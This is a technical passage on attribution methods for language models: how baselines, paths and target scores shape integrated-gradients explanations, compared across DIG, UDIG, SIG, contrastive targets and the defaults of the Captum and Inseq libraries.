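Each IG score contains the factor $x_j - x'_j$, the difference between the input and the baseline. A token whose embedding equals the baseline's therefore scores zero, whatever its role in the prediction. If the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". Similarly, an end-of-sequence token in the prompt gets no credit when the baseline is that same token, even if the model uses it to detect that the user has finished.

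This rule affects *LIG* (2026), a method for tracing how tokens influence one another within a transformer layer. One of its baselines is the output token's own vector, so that token's contribution to itself is zero by construction. *LIG* replaces this score with the token's score from a zero baseline, multiplied by the ratio of the other tokens' total under the own-vector baseline to their total under the zero baseline. If those totals are 2 and 4, a self-score of 1 becomes 0.5. The original scores already added up to the full change in output, so the extra 0.5 breaks completeness, even though the result looks more sensible.

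Some studies deliberately give certain tokens a score of zero by leaving them unchanged in the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* does this for the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, keeps the prompt template and replaces only the user's text and the image. This is reasonable for measuring what the user's text and the image contributed, but an instruction in the template could determine the answer and still score zero when IG is applied to the embeddings.

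### What stands for no information

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article about image classifiers, points out that every baseline involves assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. The problem is harder for text because there is no blank word.

| Baseline | What "no information" means | Did training include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The origin of the embedding space | Usually not |
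| Padding token | Filler that makes texts equally long | Rarely, because models normally ignore padded positions |
| Unknown token | A word outside the vocabulary | In some older models; rarely in current ones |
| Mask token | Some token is here, but hidden | Yes in BERT and masked diffusion models, no in GPT-type models |
| End-of-sequence token | The text stops here | Yes, as a boundary |
| Average embedding | A blend of the whole vocabulary | No |
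| Samples of real text | A different text | Yes |

The zero vector may not be a neutral baseline, because a real word's embedding could lie close to it. Normalisation layers also concentrate much of the change at the start of the path. Padding has a similar weakness. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that its embedding is untrained and so could lie near some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but for the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. Whether training alters it depends on the model.

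The categories also overlap. In the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested, one token serves as both padding and end of text. In the other models, Liu and colleagues avoided using beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens as filler because these can become attention sinks.

Software defaults can hide the choice of baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default IG baseline of Captum, a popular attribution library. For layer conductance, a relative of IG that scores a model's internal units, it set every token ID to 0. Among the models in the study, ID 0 is the unknown token in Llama 2 but an exclamation mark in Phi-2, so the same setting produces different baselines.

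### Mask, padding and zero compared

Sinha Roy and Kundu support their choice of the mask token as the baseline by comparing a model's output on inputs made only of mask tokens with its output on inputs made only of padding.

| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

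For a single token, the mask and padding baselines give nearly the same output. From 25 tokens on, only the mask baseline gives an output close to zero. By the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero, masks are the better choice for all but the shortest texts.

It is less clear that this makes the mask neutral. Values above 1 can't be probabilities, so these are presumably logits. A logit of zero has no special meaning on its own. In a classifier with two labels, for example, logits of 0.05 and −3 give the first label a probability of 95%. A better check would be whether the model gives the labels about equal probability on the all-mask input.

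A score with a meaningful zero avoids this difficulty. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* explains a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that rates texts for agency, the psychologists' term for being goal-oriented. Ratings can be positive or negative, so zero is neutral. The study compared four baselines on tweets, very short posts, sentences from film reviews and written accounts of verbal aggression, with 300 steps each.

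| Baseline | Faithfulness tests | Completeness residual | Output at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Good | Slightly above the mask's | Closest to zero at most lengths |
| Mask | Worst | Lowest | Further from zero than the zero vector's |
| Padding | Good | High | Close to zero only for 10 to 20 tokens |
| Average embedding | Good | High | Close to zero only for 10 to 20 tokens |

The differences in faithfulness were small, but the mask baseline ranked words least faithfully on all four collections, by a statistically significant margin. It did so even though it had the lowest residual, which means its integral was the easiest to compute. The study chose the zero vector as its baseline.

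Enguehard found the reverse on sentiment classifiers, where switching from padding to the mask improved IG greatly. One possible reason is that Enguehard's tests mask the chosen words, whereas the agency study defines its tests as removing them. A deletion test has to replace each missing word with something, and attributions that use the same replacement as their baseline may score better. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation, since IG's one clear win came from a zero baseline and depended on a deletion test that also used zeros. Neither case isolates the effect, which would require testing every baseline with every kind of deletion on the same set of models.

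### Paths between words

The points along the path may be unsuitable inputs even if both ends are acceptable. Suppose a word and the baseline have embeddings of length 1 at right angles. They are 1.41 apart, so the midpoint is 0.71 from each, and usually no other word is nearby. IG feeds the model a blend like this at every position at once, although no training text contained one. Gradients measured there may reflect behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

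Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path to keep it near real words. Discretized IG (DIG) builds the path for each word backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current point among the vocabulary's embeddings.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Adjust every coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the current point and the baseline, so that it does.
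4. Take the adjusted anchor as the next point and repeat.

The third step ensures that each coordinate moves in only one direction, a condition called monotonicity. Of the two rules for choosing the anchor, MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range, and Greedy picks the one that needs the smallest adjustment. Suppose the word is $(4,4,4)$, the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, and the neighbours are $(3,3,6)$ and $(3,4.5,4.5)$. MaxCount picks $(3,3,6)$ because it has two coordinates in range and the other neighbour has one. Greedy picks $(3,4.5,4.5)$ because two of its coordinates overshoot by 0.5 each, while $(3,3,6)$ has one that overshoots by 2.

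DIG outperformed IG on several sentiment datasets in automatic tests and human evaluation. In Sanyal and Ren's ablations, the anchor rules did better on average than picking a random neighbour.

Despite the path's name, its anchors are no longer the embeddings of real words after the adjustment. Adding steps also changes the path instead of sampling the same path more densely, so Sanyal and Ren reduce the integration error by inserting the average of each pair of consecutive points. These averages don't match real words either.

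Unlike a straight path, a bent one can also give different scores when the coordinate system changes. The forum post *Interpretability* sketches a proof that IG's straight line is the only choice that stays consistent under such changes. DIG checks monotonicity one coordinate at a time, so rotating the embedding space can change which anchors it picks. The scores can then change even if the next layer reverses the rotation and the model's predictions stay the same.

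Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG), from Sinha Roy and Kundu, keeps DIG's anchors closer to the straight line. It places evenly spaced points on the line, then looks for an anchor near each point and adjusts it as DIG does. This also keeps the anchors from bunching up, but it makes the search slower. Median completeness residuals fell from 30–110% with DIG to 15–31% with UDIG, which is still far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for with ordinary IG.

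### One word at a time

Enguehard objects to a different feature of IG. Because all the words move together, a half-way sentence may have lost the meaning of the original. Sequential IG (SIG) moves one word and keeps the others fixed. If $\bar{x}^i$ is the real text with only word $i$ masked, then

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

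The method adds up the coordinates $j$ of each word and rescales the results across the text. Completeness holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = S(x) - S(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in the target score when the mask replaces word $i$, which is occlusion with a mask. SIG, if computed exactly, therefore ranks the words in the same order as masking them one by one, but masking needs only one forward pass per word and no gradients. Like occlusion, SIG has difficulty with inputs that work together or substitute for each other.

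SIG is also slow, because it needs a separate path for every word. Running it with BERT on 2,000 film reviews took about five days on one GPU. Using fewer steps reduces the running time. On review sentences averaging 25 words, SIG with 10 steps took about as long as IG with 250 steps and had a comprehensiveness of 0.373, compared with 0.352 for IG.

### Is it the path or the baseline?

The table shows comprehensiveness with the top 20% of words masked, which both papers report for BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT on the same three datasets. Higher scores are better. The first three columns of results come from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the last three from Enguehard. SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes consist of short review sentences, and IMDb consists of full reviews.

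| Data and model | IG | DIG, padding | UDIG, mask | DIG, mask | IG, mask | SIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.345 | 0.392 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 0.304 | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.302 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.341 | 0.331 |
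| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.390 |

UDIG and DIG use different baselines as well as different paths, so the new path may not explain UDIG's higher scores. When Enguehard ran DIG from the mask, it averaged 0.29, close to UDIG's 0.30 and well above the 0.24 it averaged from padding. Plain IG from the mask averaged 0.38 and beat both discretized methods in every row. The papers used different samples of IMDb reviews and may have differed in test details, so small gaps between their scores mean little. Still, the results suggest that the baseline accounts for most of UDIG's gain and that keeping the path near real words adds little or nothing.

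In Enguehard's experiments, which also included RoBERTa, IG had higher comprehensiveness than DIG in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and SIG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven. Enguehard takes IG's advantage over DIG as evidence against the idea behind DIG, and also found that paths need not be monotonic. SIG's advantage over IG is harder to interpret because the test masks words and SIG measures the effect of masking words, so some of the advantage may come from this similarity.

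Later work has mostly kept to the straight path. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* left out DIG because it is computationally demanding and its gains on RoBERTa were inconsistent. It tested SIG from a zero baseline and found that it improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. SIG took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for IG. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses ordinary IG with only eight steps. Its baseline replaces the user's text with padding tokens, or with end-of-sequence tokens if the model has no padding token.

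The three text-specific methods were developed for classifiers, and their results don't carry over easily to models that generate text. GPT-type models have no mask token, so Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using padding or the zero vector as the baseline instead. This gives up the mask-token baseline, which seems to have produced most of the gain.

### A mask learned in training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model so that it has a proper baseline. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion language model. During training, masks hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. It thus learns that a mask means "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the baseline for IG. They argue that an attribution is faithful only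 if it meets two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity requires that the altered inputs used to define the scores were covered in training, and agreement requires that the scores predict the effects of those alterations. Zero vectors and padding fail the validity condition for ordinary autoregressive models, which write one token after another.

This is the best argument for any single baseline, because it rests on what the model learned to do with the mask, not on where the mask's embedding lies. But it applies better to the end of the path than to the middle. Training puts either a word or a mask at each position, never a vector 40% of the way between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states from training.

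The paper defines a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when the mask replaces that token, but IG scores aren't guaranteed to match this drop either. They can differ if all the tokens move together, as in ordinary IG. For example, for $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG gives each input one half, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. Masking each token in turn would satisfy both conditions without any path, but it would need one run per token. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure how closely its IG scores match the effects of masking.

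A trained mask isn't neutral for every question either. It preserves the length of the text and the position of each word, and it prompts the model to predict the hidden word. In "The capital [hidden] France is Paris", the model can easily fill in "of", so masking that word changes little. This result is right for measuring the information the model could get only from that word, but wrong for measuring what would happen if the word were removed or replaced with another.

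An autoregressive model could learn a mask through further training, and Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this. The scores would then explain the retrained model, which may not behave like the original.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply the same idea inside the network. A diffusion model fills in its answer over many steps, and their method, Diffusion Layer IG, explains the log-probability of that answer at a chosen layer and step. It runs the model once with the real prompt and once with the prompt masked, keeping the generated tokens the same in both runs. The layer's activations in these runs, $a$ and $a'$, are the ends of a straight path:

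$$\mathrm{DLIG} = (a - a')\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the target score and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. The scores add up to the effect of unmasking the whole prompt, given the text generated so far. In a check with 1,000 steps, the total was within 0.8% of the true change at all 72 combinations of layer and generation step.

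Aswal and Hudelot used the method to study why a model with 355 million parameters makes mistakes on logic puzzles that require it to follow a chain of facts among distractors. The relevant facts received nearly the same share of credit in 286 successes and 69 failures. If the model failed because it relied on distractors, that share should have been lower in the failures. The paper presents such findings as hypotheses for later experiments to confirm, because it didn't alter the facts and measure the effect.

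The meaning of the scores depends on the layer at which they are computed. After the input layer, activations at the generated positions already contain information from the prompt. The method then attributes part of the prompt's influence to those positions, so a prompt token can score lower in deeper layers even if it mattered just as much.

### Averaging over neutral inputs

An analyst can run IG with many real texts as baselines and average the scores. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its average output on those texts. Using real texts avoids an artificial starting point, and it accounted for most of the gain in Zhuo and Ge's small test on questions.

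The remaining problem is which texts to use. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) addresses it for Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order of adding the features. Shapley values also need reference data, and users often take the whole training set or a random sample for convenience. Hentschel argues that the choice should depend on the question being asked. If the question is why a model gave this output instead of its unconditional prediction (the one it would make without knowing the input), the natural reference is real data for which the model's output is close to that prediction.

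Restricting the data in this way makes every comparison explain about the same difference in output, which is also an advantage for IG. Suppose that the input has an output of 1, and that half the reference texts have an output of 0 and half an output of 1. Half the paths then explain a rise from 0 to 1 and the rest explain no change, so none explains a rise from the average of 0.5. If every reference text had an output near 0.5, all the paths would explain a rise of about 0.5.

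The scores still depend on the data. In the product example, suppose the neutral output is 0, and nine of ten neutral inputs are $(1,0)$ and one is $(0,1)$. The average scores are then 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$. These scores make sense as a measure of what sets the input apart from typical neutral inputs, since most of those already have $x_1 = 1$. But they would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the output needs $x_1$, because the output is 0 without it.

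If a language model's target score is the probability of "noir", nearly every text scores close to zero, so requiring the baseline to give a neutral prediction rules out almost no texts. IG also pairs tokens by position, so the seventh token of a sampled text serves as the baseline for the seventh token of the prompt, even though the two are unrelated. The path between the two texts then passes through blends of unrelated sentences.

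Hentschel's argument actually supports the objection that no baseline is neutral for every question. Hentschel derives a baseline from one common question, and a different question needs a different baseline.

### Reporting several baselines

Running IG from several baselines helps show how much a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. If "Columbia" ranks first from the zero vector, from padding and from a sample of real texts, its rank doesn't depend on using any one of them. If it ranks first only from padding, a report that shows only the padding result is misleading.

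Agreement across baselines doesn't prove that the token ranking is faithful, because the runs can share a flaw. The straight paths from the baselines all end at the same input, so they can all pick up the same gradient noise from a region near it where the output barely changes. If every baseline keeps the prompt template, the template's tokens get a score of zero in every run.

Disagreement between baselines is just as hard to interpret. It can mean that the path from one baseline passes through inputs the model never learned to handle, or merely that the scores describe different comparisons. Even a simple sum can produce it. For $x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are 1 and 1 from $(0,0)$ but 0 and 1 from $(1,0)$. Averaging them gives 0.5 and 1, which explains how the output differs from the average output at the two baselines, a difference few people would want to know about.

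It is more informative to decide on the question first and then choose a baseline that fits it. If the question is why two versions of a prompt got different answers, one version can be the baseline for the other, provided their tokens line up. The words they share then score zero, as they should. If the question is what information a masked diffusion model got from a document, the mask token it was trained with is a good baseline. A deletion test that replaces tokens with the same baseline can check whether the scores are right for the question. Repeating the test with a different replacement shows whether the ranking of tokens holds beyond that question.

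## What a score on generated text explains

Choosing a baseline starts with deciding what question the scores should answer, and that question is harder to state for generated text. A sentiment classifier picks one label for a review from a short, fixed list, so each word gets one score. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a software library for explaining generated text, describes the result as a matrix with one score for each pair of input token and generated token. A 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer give 50,000 scores, plus 4,950 for the influence of answer tokens on later answer tokens.

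The usual method treats each generated token as a classification over the whole vocabulary. *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, recommends explaining the tokens one at a time and averaging the scores. The formulas still work, but the scores don't have the same meaning as they do for a classifier.

A score on generated text can reflect the answer's wording rather than its meaning, because most answers have several acceptable wordings. Suppose a summary begins "The firm cut 200 jobs". Masking one sentence of the source lowers the probability of "firm" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of "company" from 0.3 to 0.6. The log-probability of the original summary falls by 0.69, so the masked sentence gets a substantial score, even though replacing "firm" with "company" wouldn't change the summary's meaning. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*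 (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares scores based on the probability of the original wording with scores that allow other wordings. For the second kind, the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and the score is the new answer's similarity to the original. The two approaches gave similar explanations for some models and tasks. However, similarity scores don't suit gradient methods, because picking discrete tokens interrupts the gradient. They also make the explanation depend on a second model's measure of similarity.

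Another reason is that the model's outputs become part of its input. Sarti and colleagues used a translation model to turn "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. It produced "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with the masculine "leraar" for "teacher" and "zijn" ("his") for "her". In the scores for "zijn", "leraar" received 0.13 and "teacher" only 0.03. By this measure, the model's own masculine noun contributed more to the wrong pronoun than the English noun did. This can't happen in a classifier, because its label never becomes part of its input.

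### What goes into choosing a token

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" rules out almost every word that doesn't end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The logit of "barking" depends on both grammar and meaning, and one score per input token can't separate them. Format and copying also affect logits. A bullet point can score highly because the model is continuing a list, and a name because the model is copying it.

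The same thing happens when a chat model acts as a classifier. Even with only two labels, the model chooses its answer from its whole vocabulary, so the prompt also has to make it reply with a label. A Captum tutorial gives Llama 2 four labelled film reviews, then asks it to label another, favourable review "Positive" or "Negative". The tutorial concludes that the examples made the correct answer less likely. The attribution target is the log-probability of that answer, which can fall because "Negative" became more likely or because the model became more likely to start with some other word. Only a shift towards "Negative" would show that the examples affected the model's judgement of the review.

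A small example separates the two effects. A prompt contains a review with the word "dull" and an instruction to answer "Positive" or "Negative". Both labels start with a logit of 0. The instruction adds 3 to each, and "dull" adds 2 to "Negative". The only other candidate is "The", which would start a full sentence and has a constant logit of 2. The final logits are 5 for "Negative", 3 for "Positive" and 2 for "The", so "Negative" has a probability of 0.844.

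The instruction scores 3 and "dull" scores 2 when the target is the logit of "Negative". The instruction therefore seems to matter more than the review, although it doesn't favour either label. When the target is the log-probability, IG from a baseline with neither the instruction nor "dull" gives 1.05 to the instruction and 1.02 to "dull". Both results correctly describe what made the word "Negative" likely, but they don't explain why the model chose it over the other label.

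### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should also state which question the scores answer. The format for doing so, the Attribution Contract, has five parts whose initials spell SCOPE.

| Choice | What it specifies | Example for "Le chien est noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "Le chien est", or nothing |
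| Output | The text to explain | "noir", or the whole sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | Which tokens can receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the prefix |

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three common settings.

| Setting | Question | Tokens that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
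| Local next-token | What in the text so far made "noir" likely? | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | Given "Le chien est", what in the prompt made "noir" likely? | Prompt |
| Span-level | What in the prompt made the whole sentence likely? | Prompt |

In the local setting, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words show that a French adjective comes next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, it goes mainly to "black". The span-level setting explains the sum of the log-probabilities of all four words, each conditioned on the words that actually precede it.

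Holding the prefix fixed means keeping it in the model's input at its real value throughout. This differs from computing the local scores and then hiding those of the prefix. In the product example $x_1 x_2$, with $x_1$ as the prompt and $x_2$ as the prefix, hiding the prefix's score leaves the prompt with 0.5, but holding the prefix at 1 gives the prompt the full score of 1. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the scores add up to what the prompt contributes given the prefix.

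### How much the choice changes the scores

Nguyen measured these effects on 120 questions from a public dataset, using answers of up to 16 tokens and the same model and IG set-up as in the expert-routing experiment. When every token in the text so far could receive credit, the attribution mass split as follows.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution mass |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
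| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The template tokens mark the start of the text and the boundaries between turns. Much of their share fell on the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink. Without the template tokens, the prefix would have 45% of the mass and the question 39%. These shares are for short answers. They could be quite different for long ones, because the first token of an answer has no prefix and the prefix grows with each later token.

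Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix can receive credit, or stays fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

Each change replaced about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens. The largest disagreement is between explaining a probability and explaining its logarithm. Their gradients rank the prompt tokens identically at any single input, but integrating them along an IG path gives different rankings, because explaining the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where the token being explained is already likely.

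Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since the completeness residuals in the expert-routing experiment are large. A useful control would compare two runs that should agree, such as runs on the same target with different numbers of steps. Without one, it is hard to know how far error alone would lower the correlations below 1.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false claim that isn't in the source. An engineer computes attributions for the false word, with the source and the unfinished summary as input. Most of the attribution falls on the summary's earlier words and little on the source. The engineer concludes that the source had nothing to do with the error and that the model made it up from its own text.

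The self-attribution fallacy is Nguyen's term for reading a local next-token score as evidence about the prompt. The scores may be correct, since the preceding words in any fluent sentence, true or false, strongly influence the prediction of the next one. To find out which part of the source led to the false word, the engineer should hold the summary fixed up to that word and attribute only to the source. The distinction affects the repair, because scores on the summary point to how the model continues its own text, while scores on the source point to a passage in the document.

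If the summary is held fixed, a misleading passage can score close to zero even when it caused an earlier word that then caused the error. Finding the passage requires tracing credit back through the generated text. Leaving out the prefix can also hide a real cause, as it would have hidden "leraar" in the Dutch translation.

Nguyen's experiment shows that the prefix gets enough mass to mislead someone, but measuring how often people draw the wrong conclusion would take a user study.

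### Why this token and not another

Yin and Neubig change the target score instead. A contrastive target compares the produced token $t$ with a named alternative $a$, which they call the foil. For gradient times input, with logits as the model's outputs, the score of input token $i$ is

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i}(z_t - z_a)\cdot x_i$$

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. In the "barking" example, "dog" gets the credit when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" gets it when the alternative is "walking". In the film review example, contrasting the two labels removes the credit given to the instruction.

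| Target score | Instruction | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Negative" | 3 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "Negative", IG | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Logit of "Negative" minus logit of "Positive" | 0 | 2 |
| Logit of "Negative" minus logit of "The" | 3 | 2 |

The cancellation is exact only because the instruction affects both labels equally. A real instruction might favour one label slightly, and the contrast would then show that effect.

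Yin and Neubig subtract the gradients before taking the norm, and this order matters. Suppose a token's gradient is $(1, 0)$ for one logit and $(0, 1)$ for the other. Both have a norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0, as if the token had no effect on the choice. Subtracting the gradients first gives $(1, -1)$, whose norm is not zero.

A logit difference also avoids output saturation, because it doesn't pass through the softmax. Suppose the review contained five words like "dull", each adding 2 to the logit of "Negative". That logit would be 13, and the probability of "Negative" would be 0.99994. Gradient times input would still give each word 2 on the logit difference, but only 0.00012 on the log-probability and about 0.0002 on a difference between two probabilities. Saturation inside the network, for example in attention, can affect all of these targets.

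*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces outputs back to training documents, addresses the same fading with a target that needs no named alternative. It uses the log-odds of the produced token, up to a sign:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the log-odds equals the gradient of the log-probability, scaled by $1/(1-p_t)$. The scores therefore don't shrink when the model is confident, and at any single input they rank the tokens in the same order as scores from the log-probability. However, the comparison is with all the alternatives at once. In the film review example, "dull" would score 2 and the instruction 0.81, because some of the remaining probability belongs to "The".

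### What depends on the alternative

The usefulness of a contrastive score depends on which tokens are compared. Contrasting "Negative" with "The" gives the instruction a score of 3 and "dull" a score of 2, the same as the plain logit. These scores explain why the model replied with a label instead of a sentence, but not why that label was "Negative".

Yin and Neubig studied this dependence by comparing the word the model produced with 10,000 common vocabulary items as alternatives, then grouping the alternatives that gave similar scores. When the model produced "he", one group consisted of feminine words such as "she", "her" and "herself". When it produced "black", one group contained other colours and another contained nationalities and regions. In a sentence about general relativity leading up to "black", the word "relativity" helped separate "black" from the other colours.

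The alternative token should also stay the same while the input changes. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the correct answer's token with the highest-scoring alternative and fixes both before changing anything inside the model. If the alternative could change during the experiment, the target score would have a kink at each switch. Fixing both tokens also means the same target works whether or not the model answers correctly.

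Words are harder to contrast when they span more than one token. Inseq's *Step Functions* documentation gives the example of "helpless", which a tokenizer might split into "hel" and "pless", and "helpful", which it might split into "hel", "pf" and "ul". The first tokens are identical, so their contrast is zero, and the remaining tokens don't line up. Inseq pairs the two texts token by token unless the user specifies another alignment.

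### Tests of contrastive targets

Yin and Neubig first tested whether contrastive scores identify the word that determines a grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on 12 types of sentence pairs. Overall, contrastive scores matched the expected words better than ordinary scores did, and the advantage was usually larger when the expected word was further from the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The test assumes that the models rely on the same words as the grammar rules do, so it partly tests plausibility.

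They also asked 10 graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, 4,000 guesses in all.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 52.3% |

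The contrast improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. The gain is small even though the task suits contrastive explanations unusually well, since the students chose between the same two words that the explanation compared. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance with any explanation.

Sarti and colleagues tested contrasts on translations from Turkish, whose pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". They compared the two English pronouns for 49 occupations and correlated the differences with the share of women in each occupation. The difference in the pronoun's probability had a correlation of −0.44, which they take as support for contrastive approaches, but this difference is a property of the output rather than an attribution score. Attribution to the occupation word, which ought to drive the choice of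 pronoun, had correlations of 0.00 for the gradient, −0.01 for gradient times input and 0.17 for IG, none of them significant. Part of the reason may be that the attribution scores were L2 norms, which discard signs.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on realistic errors. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, found the first wrong token in each answer and compared it with a token that would have corrected the answer. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not push the model towards "and" over the comma, although it did in a larger model.

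Most failures did not allow such a comparison.

| Benchmark | Failures with a usable pair | Failures without a suitable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 (tasks for agents) | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Tan and colleagues excluded the remaining failures for other reasons, such as answers that never ended. The figures are approximate, since the published shares for IFEval add up to 107%. The main obstacle was their strict rule that substituting the alternative token must lead to a correct answer. This rule makes the comparison meaningful but excludes errors that changing a single token cannot fix.

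The token scores alone were enough to identify the problem in most of the usable cases on every benchmark except MATH, where many errors remained unexplained. In one unexplained MATH error, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit after "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", and highlighting the prompt can't show where such a calculation went wrong.

Deciding whether a map reveals a problem also takes judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of the programming cases. Tan and colleagues didn't run the same analysis with an ordinary logit as the target, so the study shows what contrastive scores can reveal but not how much of that is due to the contrast.

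Tan and colleagues checked how much the choice of alternative mattered. For 12 failures, they tried three other plausible alternatives, and on average 7.51 of the 10 highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Yin and Neubig's finding that different alternatives require different evidence. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues' alternatives were all plausible replacements for the same mistake, whereas Yin and Neubig's ranged over much of the vocabulary.

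### What Captum and Inseq compute by default

By default, scores from two widely used libraries explain different things. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Captum's tools for generated text. The table compares the libraries' defaults for gradient methods on GPT-type models.

| | Captum | Inseq |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | Log-probability of each token | Probability of each token |
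| Generated prefix | No scores | Scores alongside the prompt |
| Numbers within an embedding | Signed sum | L2 norm |
| Scaling | None | Scores for each generated token sum to 1 |

Captum's source code appends the generated tokens unchanged to the prompt and drops any scores at their positions. This doesn't match Nguyen's description of both libraries as typically working in the local setting, where the prefix can receive credit. At the embedding layer, Captum's approach amounts to the prompt-conditioned setting. At deeper layers, the generated positions also carry information from the prompt, so dropping their scores discards part of the prompt's influence. Captum's gradient tools offer only the log-probability as a target, while Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists the probability as an option for perturbation methods.

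Translation models often have a separate encoder for the source text, and for these models Inseq leaves out the generated prefix unless the user asks for it. Inseq's source code includes a warning that the scores then don't correctly reflect the overall importance of the input. GPT-type models have no separate source text, so Inseq always includes the prefix.

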